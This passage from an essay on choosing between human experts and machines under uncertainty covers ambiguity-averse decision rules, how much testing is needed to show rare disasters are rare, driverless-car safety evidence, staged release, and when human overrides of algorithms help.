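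The comparison also makes the humans look too predictable, because it assumes that their errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.02 between errors would give them roughly the same standard deviation as the machine, though their average would still be 300 errors per batch.

### When nobody knows the disaster rate

These calculations treat the probabilities as known. But nobody knows how often a new machine will cause a disaster, and the evidence may not support even a rough estimate. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity".

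The classic argument that ambiguity matters comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked people, including leading economists and statisticians, to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They would win $100 for drawing a ball of a given colour. Most preferred the known urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

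No set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Anyone who prefers the known urn for red apparently thinks red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn for black, they apparently think black is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn too, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Yet many of these people kept their preferences after thinking them over. Ellsberg described them as acting conservatively, as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they did not expect it. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable. These were hypothetical choices by people he happened to meet, so they show that some thoughtful people reason this way, but not how common it is.

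A hospital can be in a similar position. Suppose it knows only that the machine's disaster rate is between 0 and 1 in 1,000, and that each disaster adds 1,000 units of loss. The machine's expected loss per case is then between 0.1 units, if there are no disasters, and 1.1 units. The human's is 0.3, assuming for now that the human causes no disasters. The break-even disaster rate, 1 in 5,000, is within the machine's possible range, so the hospital can't tell which is better.

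One rule for such cases is to judge each option by its worst plausible expected result and choose the option whose worst result is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule its standard mathematical form:

value of an option = the lowest expected utility it has under any probability in the set C

where C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker considers possible. They proved that people who satisfy certain conditions choose as if they followed this rule. Most of the conditions are familiar from ordinary decision theory, such as having consistent preferences. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who finds two options equally good never thinks a mixture of them is worse. The mixture can protect against uncertainty. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on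 guarantees a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

Under maxmin, the hospital would compare the machine's worst expected loss, 1.1, with the human's 0.3 and choose the human. The choice depends on the upper limit of the range of disaster rates. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the machine's worst expected loss would be 0.2 and the hospital would choose the machine. Gilboa and Schmeidler do not say how to choose the limit, because in their theorem the set of probabilities comes from a person's preferences. Evidence that made a high disaster rate look much less likely would also not change the choice if it left the limit above 1 in 5,000.

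A less extreme rule gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case. If the worst case has a weight of w, the machine's score is

w × 1.1 + (1 − w) × 0.1 = 0.1 + w

so the hospital chooses the machine if w is below 0.2. Ellsberg suggested weighing the worst case against a best estimate instead. If the hospital's best estimate is one disaster in 10,000 cases, the machine's estimated loss is 0.2, and the hospital chooses the machine if the worst case has a weight below about 0.11. Either way, a fairly small dose of pessimism is enough to cancel the machine's better average record. This is because the worst case is so bad that it would cost the hospital four times as much, compared with using the human, as the best case would save.

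### Splitting the cases

A hospital can split its cases between human experts and machines. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, compares policy-making under ambiguity to investing. An investor who can't tell whether shares or bonds will do better can buy some of each.

Manski's example is an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole population survives or nobody does. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. He thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy when everyone must be treated at once. The case for splitting becomes much stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because the results from the first wave show which treatment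 to give the second.

He chooses the shares by minimax regret, which means making the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice one could have made with full knowledge.

Suppose the hospital gives a share s of its cases to the machine. If the machine turns out to cause no disasters, the hospital should have given it every case. It loses 0.2 units on each case it gave to the human, so its regret is 0.2 × (1 − s) per case. If the machine turns out to have the highest disaster rate, it costs 0.8 units more per case than the human, and the regret is 0.8 × s. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens when s is 0.2. The hospital would therefore send 20% of its cases to the machine. Manski gives the general formula

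share for the new option = (U − W) ÷ (U − L)

where W is the known welfare under the existing option, and U and L are the highest and lowest possible welfare under the new one. Since a loss is negative welfare, the hospital's figures are −0.3, −0.1 and −1.1, which again give 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20%.

The largest possible regret is 0.16 units per case with this split, 0.2 if the human decides every case and 0.8 if the machine does. The split is therefore only slightly better than leaving every case to the human, and a hospital that had to choose one decider would choose the human under this rule too. Splitting also produces evidence about the machine's disaster rate. If that evidence lowered the upper limit on the rate to 1 in 2,000, the machine's share of cases would rise to 40%. The share would be 80% at 1 in 4,000 and 100% at 1 in 5,000.

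Manski calls this adaptive diversification. In his example, the share of pupils in a summer programme that prepares them for high school rises from 32.5% to 100% over four years as results come in. A hospital would probably learn more slowly, because ruling out rare disasters takes far more cases than measuring an average exam result.

One objection to splitting cases between humans and machines is that it treats similar people differently. Two patients with the same symptoms might get different diagnoses because one was assigned to a doctor and the other to the machine. Manski replies that if the hospital assigns patients at random, everyone has the same chance of getting either decider. Societies already accept equal chances of different treatment in jury service, random tax audits and medical trials. But they often insist on identical treatment, such as the same tax for people with the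 same income. Manski accepts that a society may reject splitting for this reason. He returns to the issue in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025).

Splitting the cases also works only if a failure harms just those assigned to the machine. Manski's counterexample is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. In a hospital, a wrong ECG reading harms one patient, so sending the machine 20% of the cases limits the harm. A program that can erase the record system endangers every patient even if it handles only 20% of them. The hospital would have to restrict what the program can do as well as how many cases it gets.

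### Is caution about unknown odds rational?

Some economists think a rational decision-maker should give ambiguity no special weight. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that if we accept the choices in Ellsberg's experiment as rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as being swayed by sunk costs or avoiding information.

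*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example of someone who would pay to avoid information. Two urns hold 10 marbles each, 10 black and 10 white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble comes from. You can accept a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and costs you 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly 50%, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn matches a shortage in the other. The bet is worth 1 on average, so you should take it.

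Now suppose someone offers to tell you, before you decide, which urn the coin selected. You have no idea what that urn contains, so once you know which one it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bet's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3. Under maxmin you would refuse the bet and get nothing. If you foresee this, you would pay any amount less than 1 not to be told.

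The same thing could happen to a hospital that has one of two versions of a program, with equal probability, and knows only that their disaster rates add up to 3 in 10,000. The average rate is 1.5 in 10,000, which gives the program an expected loss of 0.25 units per case, so the hospital prefers it to the human, whose expected loss is 0.3. If the vendor then reveals which version the hospital has, the hospital knows only that this version's rate is between 0 and 3 in 10,000. The program's worst expected loss is now 0.4, so under maxmin the hospital switches to the human. Before the vendor told it, the hospital would have accepted up to 0.05 units of extra loss per case to avoid learning the version number.

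This is a serious objection, because a hospital adopting an unpredictable machine needs all the information it can get about the machine. The problem can't arise for someone with precise probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers such a person's expected utility, as measured before the evidence arrives.

Bradley and Steele do not conclude that everyone must have precise probabilities. They prefer decision rules that never require people to avoid free evidence, even if the rules sometimes permit it. They defend a rule that permits any option unless another is better under all the probabilities considered possible. This rule does not require the hospital to pay to avoid evidence, but it gives little help with the original choice. The machine is better at some disaster rates and worse at others, so the rule permits either decider.

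Requiring a single probability also creates a problem, because the decision can depend on how the hospital arrives at the number. If the hospital considers every disaster rate from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equally likely, the average is 1 in 2,000. The machine's expected loss is 0.6, and the hospital should choose the human. If it relies instead on an engineer's best estimate of 1 in 10,000, the machine's expected loss is 0.2, and the hospital should choose the machine. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that the Bayesian method, which uses such probabilities, doesn't specify what makes a belief reasonable. Manski warns more generally that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is.

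For ordinary hospital decisions, a probability estimate seems the better starting point if there is enough evidence to defend one. There are many cases and most of the harm adds up, so looking only at the worst case means giving up a real saving of 0.2 units per case because of a disaster rate that may be far from the truth. If a disaster would be irreversible or would overwhelm the hospital, managers can count it as more harmful instead of using a more pessimistic rule. Without a defensible estimate, minimax regret at least uses both ends of the range, but it too depends on the upper limit. Raising that limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would cut the machine's share from 20% to 10%, and for a new system the limit may be little more than a guess.

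### The human's unknown failures

So far the human's expected loss has been exactly 0.3, with no unknown disasters. This resembles the common practice of keeping the existing option unless there is strong evidence that the new one is better. Manski criticises that practice and sees no intrinsic reason to treat wrongly adopting a new option as worse than wrongly keeping an old one. His own formula still assumes that people know from experience how well the existing option works, which is doubtful for human experts whose errors often go unrecorded.

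Suppose that the human's disaster rate is also unknown and lies in the same range, from 0 to 1 in 1,000. The human's expected loss is then between 0.3 and 1.3. The answer changes under two of the rules, and the others favour the machine more strongly.

| Rule | If the human causes no disasters | If the human's disaster rate is just as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 for each uncertain rate | Machine (0.2 against 0.3) | Machine (0.2 against 0.4) |
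| Maxmin | Human (0.3 against 1.1) | Machine (1.1 against 1.3) |
| Weighing the worst case against the best | Machine if the worst case has a weight below 0.2 | Machine, whatever the weight |
| Minimax regret | 20% of cases to the machine | 60% of cases to the machine |

The 60% comes from the same reasoning as before. The machine is better by 1.2 units per case if only the human causes disasters, and worse by 0.8 if only the machine does. Dividing 1.2 by the sum of these two numbers, 2.0, gives 0.6.

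Giving the human and the machine the same range of possible disaster rates is probably too generous to the machine. Physicians have read ECGs for about a century, and hospitals would surely have noticed if one reading in every 1,000 led to a disaster costing 1,000 units. But it would also be wrong to assume that the human's disaster rate is zero, as the old advice on babies' sleeping position shows. If the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 for the human and 1 in 1,000 for the machine, the hospital would still choose the human under maxmin, and would send about 27% of its cases to the machine under minimax regret.

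## How much testing shows that rare disasters are rare enough?

A hospital needs about 15,000 test cases with no disasters to be 95% confident that a machine causes them in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases. In the running example, 1 in 5,000 is the break-even rate when a disaster does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. For worse disasters, the number of cases needed soon exceeds what anyone can test.

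### The rule of three

These numbers come from the rule of three: if a machine handles n cases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on its disaster rate is about 3 ÷ n. To see why, suppose the true rate is r. Each case passes without a disaster with probability 1 − r, so n independent cases all do so with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − r) is very close to −r when r is small.

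| Disaster rate to rule out | Cases needed without a disaster | Time at 20 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | about a week |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2.5 months |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 20 years |
| 1 in 5 million | 15 million | 2,000 years |

A machine can be good enough and still fail this test. If its true disaster rate is 1 in 10,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 cases without a disaster. After one disaster, the hospital would need about 23,700 cases in total, with no second disaster, to support the same claim.

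The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If a hospital tests a program on ten ECGs from each of 1,500 patients, the ten from one patient may be nearly identical. In the worst case, the 15,000 tracings are worth only 1,500 tests, and the bound is 1 in 500. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Allowing for dependence between tests led to more cautious conclusions in the long run, although confidence still rose with each success.

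The system must also stay the same throughout the test, and the test conditions must match those of actual use. Software companies regularly violate the first requirement by releasing updates. The second is hard to check, because nobody can list every situation a machine will encounter. If none of the 15,000 tracings came from a patient with a pacemaker, the hospital has learned almost nothing about how the system performs on patients who have one.

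### Why engineers can't prove extreme reliability by testing

Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

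They then ask what a clean test is worth to someone with no prior opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for another t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

so 1,000 clean hours give an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, engineers would first have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

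Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Engineers usually correct faults as they find them, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, leaving those that almost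 never cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to reveal such a problem in a very reliable system. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours, there is about a 92% chance that a hundred years of testing would find no joint failures.

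These results apply to extremely demanding targets, and people have sometimes applied them too broadly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who say they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. Their 1993 article also mentions robotic surgery as a task at which humans are known to fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A hospital that only needs to rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000 would find the testing difficult but possible.

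### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is what someone believes before the test, and updates it as results arrive. This can greatly reduce the testing needed, but a badly chosen prior can make a machine look safer than it is.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to limit that danger with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It asks engineers only for a claim they might be able to defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than our target". Many different priors fit this claim, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After n clean cases, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

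θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the engineers' target, θ is their prior confidence of having met it, and p is the highest acceptable rate. The formula places all the remaining doubt just above p, where a machine is too dangerous but as hard as possible to catch.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing that their program causes disasters in no more than 1 in 500,000 cases. With this formula, they need about 3,800 clean cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. If they are only 10% confident of this before testing, they need about 26,000 clean cases, which is more than the rule of three requires.

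In the first example, most of the confidence comes from the prior, since the test only raises it from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a prior could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can check it more thoroughly than a neural network. It could also come from the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence, but only if the ninth product is like the other eight, which is doubtful for a new kind of AI system.

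### How far must a driverless car drive?

Driving is a useful test of these ideas because there are good records of both miles and deaths. In 2013, Americans drove almost 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

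| What the cars must demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect a difference. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

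Zhao and colleagues recalculated the first figure with their own, more conservative method. Engineers who were 90% confident that their cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while those who were only 10% confident would need 476 million. If deaths occur during the test, the conservative method requires many more miles than the standard one. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion.

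Kalra and Paddock estimated that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. The software engineer Derek Jones called this "just silly", because 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Jones on an engineering mailing list, Strigini (2025) points out that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could prove before releasing its cars to the public. A fleet of 100,000 cars on ordinary roads has already been released, and if the cars are dangerous, people will die while the evidence accumulates.

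### The cost of waiting

People also die while regulators wait. In a second RAND report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of futures they simulated, and in some it saved more than half a million over the long term.

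A rough calculation shows where such large numbers come from. If self-driving cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of all driving, they save about 330 lives a year at the 2013 death rate. If they are 90% safer and do half of all driving, they save about 14,700. Early release does little good at first, but if it brings that higher level of safety and use forward by five years, it saves about 74,000 lives. The argument depends on early release making the cars improve or spread sooner. It would be much weaker if companies could learn as much from private testing, or if a terrible early crash turned the public against the technology.

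The improvement may also level off. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, after a long history of corrections, a further correction is as likely to make the software worse as better. A regulator also could not check before release that the cars were 10% safer, because by Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a difference that small in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Strigini also objects on ethical grounds that rapid adoption shifts risk from future road users to present ones. Most of the people killed by immature cars are not the people whom better cars would save later.

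### What the driverless record shows

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. The project later became Waymo, whose driverless taxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

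Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The human benchmark came mainly from police crash reports for the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes and for where the taxis drive. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

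These differences are much too large to be due to chance, and detecting improvements this large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and their choice of benchmark affects the result. Outsiders can check the crashes against reports that companies must file with the federal government, though they depend on Waymo for the mileage. As a partial check, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Waymo researchers also took part in that study, and liability claims leave out harm for which the other driver was responsible.

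The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even if the cars caused no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on their death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, almost five times the human rate. It is reasonable to expect cars that cause far fewer serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too, but this assumes that their rare failures are no more lethal than human ones, which is uncertain for an unpredictable machine.

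### When a whole fleet fails

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco's customers, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections across the city and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many asked at once that the cars had to wait for answers.

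The cars' failures were correlated, and the number of miles driven could not reveal this risk. A single car at a single dark signal gets its answer quickly, so a pilot project with a few cars could have tested thousands of dark signals without finding a problem. The failure required a large fleet and a widespread power cut at the same time. It did little direct harm compared with a serious crash, but stranded cars can block ambulances and fire engines, and crash statistics would not include the resulting harm.

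Waymo's cars shared another fault in how they handled school buses. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped buses. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo updated its software. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

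### What can replace impossible tests

One option is to make a disaster less harmful, so that it doesn't have to be so rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British guideline that nuclear engineers should never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Any further safety has to come from separate systems. A hospital could apply the same principle by keeping backups that a program can't alter. If this makes erased records as harmful as 10 ordinary errors instead of 1,000, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 50, and 150 clean cases are enough instead of 15,000. The hospital would have to test the backups too, but that is much easier than predicting every way an AI system might fail.

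Simulation can supply more test cases. By 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation. But Littlewood and Strigini note in their later article that more simulated tests shift the doubt to the test equipment. Engineers need to know that the simulated world is realistic and that the test software recognises a wrong response. A simulation of dark traffic lights would have missed the San Francisco failure unless someone had also thought to simulate a queue for remote staff.

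Some uncertainty will therefore remain at release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as circular, because only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty that makes large-scale use hard to justify. It recommends that developers base the decision to release on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture.

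Staged release makes the circle less dangerous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases a few cars and adds more as evidence of safe operation accumulates. At each stage, the company estimates the chance of operating without a failure for a limited period, instead of trying to prove the cars safe for their whole lifetime. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues think some form of this practice is inevitable, since any safety claim made before release may be wrong.

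Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion who has seen 10,000 clean cases should expect a 91% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean, but only a 10% chance that the next 90,000 will be. Dividing the 90,000 into stages lets people stop after the first failure, before every hospital is using the program, though it doesn't make a failure less likely.

A hospital could combine staged release with the minimax-regret shares described earlier. Suppose 3,000 test cases without a disaster have put the upper bound on the disaster rate at 1 in 1,000, so the hospital gives the machine 20% of its 20 daily cases. If no disaster occurs, the share rises to 40% after a total of 6,000 cases, 80% after 12,000 and 100% after 15,000. One hospital would need more than four and a half years to reach the last stage. Ten hospitals that pooled their results could reach it in less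 than six months, but only if they used the same version of the machine on similar patients.

Staged release is useful only if somebody is watching for failures and can stop the machine. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that plan for this from the start, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change as evidence arrives. Because disasters are rare, monitors also have to study lesser events such as near misses, but these can be misleading. For example, test drivers may take control less often because the car has improved or because they have come to trust it too much, and Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on the trend in these takeovers.

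After each software change, engineers must decide how much the earlier testing still counts. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If engineers were certain that the new version was no more dangerous, they could count all those miles. If they are 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and if they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the engineers' strong prior belief was about the old version and no longer fully applies to the new one.

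Moving an unchanged system to a new setting causes a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 200 clean trials in the new setting justify 84% confidence that the system is safe enough there. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises this only to about 90%, and more trials in the old setting would add very little.

If a hospital handles 20 cases a day and its vendor updates the program every three months, each version handles only about 1,800 cases. If the hospital treated every version as a new program, it could never show that the disaster rate was below about 1 in 600. It can do better by asking for fewer updates and by running each new version on its stored cases before using it on patients. The stored cases can show whether an update has brought back an old failure, but a new kind of failure may appear only on cases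 the hospital has never seen.

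## When expert and machine disagree, whose judgment should prevail?

When a machine that is right in 90 of 100 cases disagrees with a physician who is right in 70, the machine is probably right. Whether the physician should always defer depends on how well physicians can recognise the disagreements in which their own judgment is better, which the two scores don't measure. Most of the people researchers have studied can't reliably recognise such cases, but a few can.

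### The argument for giving way

Millar and Kerr divide the cases into four kinds: the human and the machine are both right, both are wrong, only the machine is right, or only the human is right. In the first two, neither judgment is better than the other. The last two look alike at the bedside because nobody yet knows the outcome. Millar and Kerr set aside obvious malfunctions, such as Watson's mistake about Toronto, and disagreements that leave enough time to compare reasons.

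Millar and Kerr apply the principle of evidence-based practice, which they say gives evidence a "normative pull". A pharmacist who follows the principle recommends acetaminophen for a high fever instead of a less effective drug. An expert machine, by definition, has strong evidence behind it, so the same principle favours following it. They conclude that such a machine should have authority over the decision and not merely inform the human who makes it.

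They also point out that overriding the machine is harder to defend afterwards than following it. If the patient dies, a physician who followed the machine can cite its record, but one who overrode it has to explain why they preferred the less reliable judgment.

Sometimes a physician who overrides the machine saves the patient. Millar and Kerr say that this is always a case of moral luck, a term from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel for judging people by results they did not control. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a pedestrian, we blame that driver far more. A physician whose override succeeds may likewise have had no better reason for it than a colleague whose override killed someone. Millar and Kerr accept that the successful physician may have shown real expertise in that case, but they argue that the success doesn't give anyone a method for deciding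 the next one.

Millar and Kerr argue that experts who disagree usually each think the evidence is clearly on their side, so telling physicians to override the machine only when there is clear evidence against it can't settle whom to follow.

They admit that the machine's record can justify following its advice but may not explain why it gave a particular answer. If a patient dies after the hospital followed the machine against a physician's advice, the hospital may have only statistics to offer a court. This is a problem for liability law, but it doesn't make the physician's judgment any more accurate.

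### How often the machine is right in a disagreement

Suppose the question has only two answers, such as whether an artery is blocked, and the errors of the human and the machine are independent. Out of 100 cases, we should expect:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of them, or about 79%.

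Their errors probably aren't independent, since a blurred tracing is hard for anyone to read. If both are wrong in w of the 100 cases, then

share of disagreements in which the machine is right = (30 − w) ÷ (40 − 2w)

The overlap w can be anything from 0 to 10, so the machine is right in 75% to 100% of the disagreements.

The size of the machine's lead matters more. If the human is right in 88 cases instead of 70, and the errors are independent, the machine is right in only 55% of disagreements. A physician well above average may be the better judge, so a hospital can't apply the 79% figure to all its staff.

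The number of possible answers also matters. A physician and a machine that name different diseases can both be wrong. If they name different diseases in the three cases that both get wrong, they disagree in 37 cases. The machine is right in 73% of these, the physician in 19% and neither in 8%.

Such averages are the best guide we have to a particular patient when we know nothing else about them. Some people object that averages don't apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that we may know more about this delinquent than that he comes from a broken home, but if we don't, we should use the 80%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, whose comparison of experts with formulas came up earlier, replied that someone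 forced to play Russian roulette once would still prefer a revolver with one bullet to one with five, although the event is unique.

The answer that is more likely to be right isn't always the safer one to act on. Suppose the machine reports an open artery, the physician sees a blockage, and the machine is right in 79% of such cases. Following the machine then carries a 21% risk of missing a blockage, and following the physician carries a 79% risk of a false alarm. Calling the cath lab does less harm on average if a miss is more than about 3.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. The physician's reading counts here as evidence of a possible blockage but has no special authority, because the same reasoning would favour a call if the machine saw a blockage and the physician didn't.

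### How a human could recognise the exceptions

Millar and Kerr assume that nothing distinguishes the 7 disagreements in which the human is right from the 27 in which the machine is right. If some sign distinguished them, the physician could override the machine when the sign was present and defer to it otherwise.

The sign doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be much more common when the physician is right. If it is present in a share a of the 7 cases and a share b of the 27, overriding the machine helps when

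7 × a > 27 × b

so the sign must be nearly four times as common in the cases where the physician is right. Suppose the sign is that the physician feels certain. If physicians feel certain in 6 of the 7 cases and in 9 of the 27, their overrides correct 6 errors and cause 9, and the hospital gets 87 cases right instead of 90. If they feel certain in only 3 of the 27, it gets 93 right.

Meehl's professor with the broken leg, described earlier, is an extreme example of a useful sign. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, everyone agrees that it will keep him from the cinema, and the formula didn't account for it. The formula may also omit an impression that the professor looked tired this morning, but people could disagree about whether he was tired and what follows from it.

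Emergency departments also have "broken-leg" cases, in which a person notices a decisive fact that the machine's reading doesn't take into account. A nurse may notice that someone attached the electrodes in the wrong places, or that the tracing has another patient's name on it. The machine's track record comes from properly recorded and labelled tracings, so it is no reason to trust the reading of this one. Millar and Kerr are right that feeling sure is a poor reason to override, but two people can confirm a wrong name on a tracing in seconds. The practical question is whether people override machines mainly for reasons like this.

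### What happens when people override

Bail judges in the United States override algorithms often enough for researchers to measure the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall (54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release).

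A judge may override an algorithm because she misjudges the risk or simply because she is more lenient. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her choices with the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. They then measured the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They used the records of judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

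On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is more reliable, since it barely changed when the researchers used other methods or counted only violent crime.

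The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To see whether this was luck, the researchers divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64. The differences between judges therefore largely reflect skill, and Millar and Kerr go too far when they say that a successful override is always luck.

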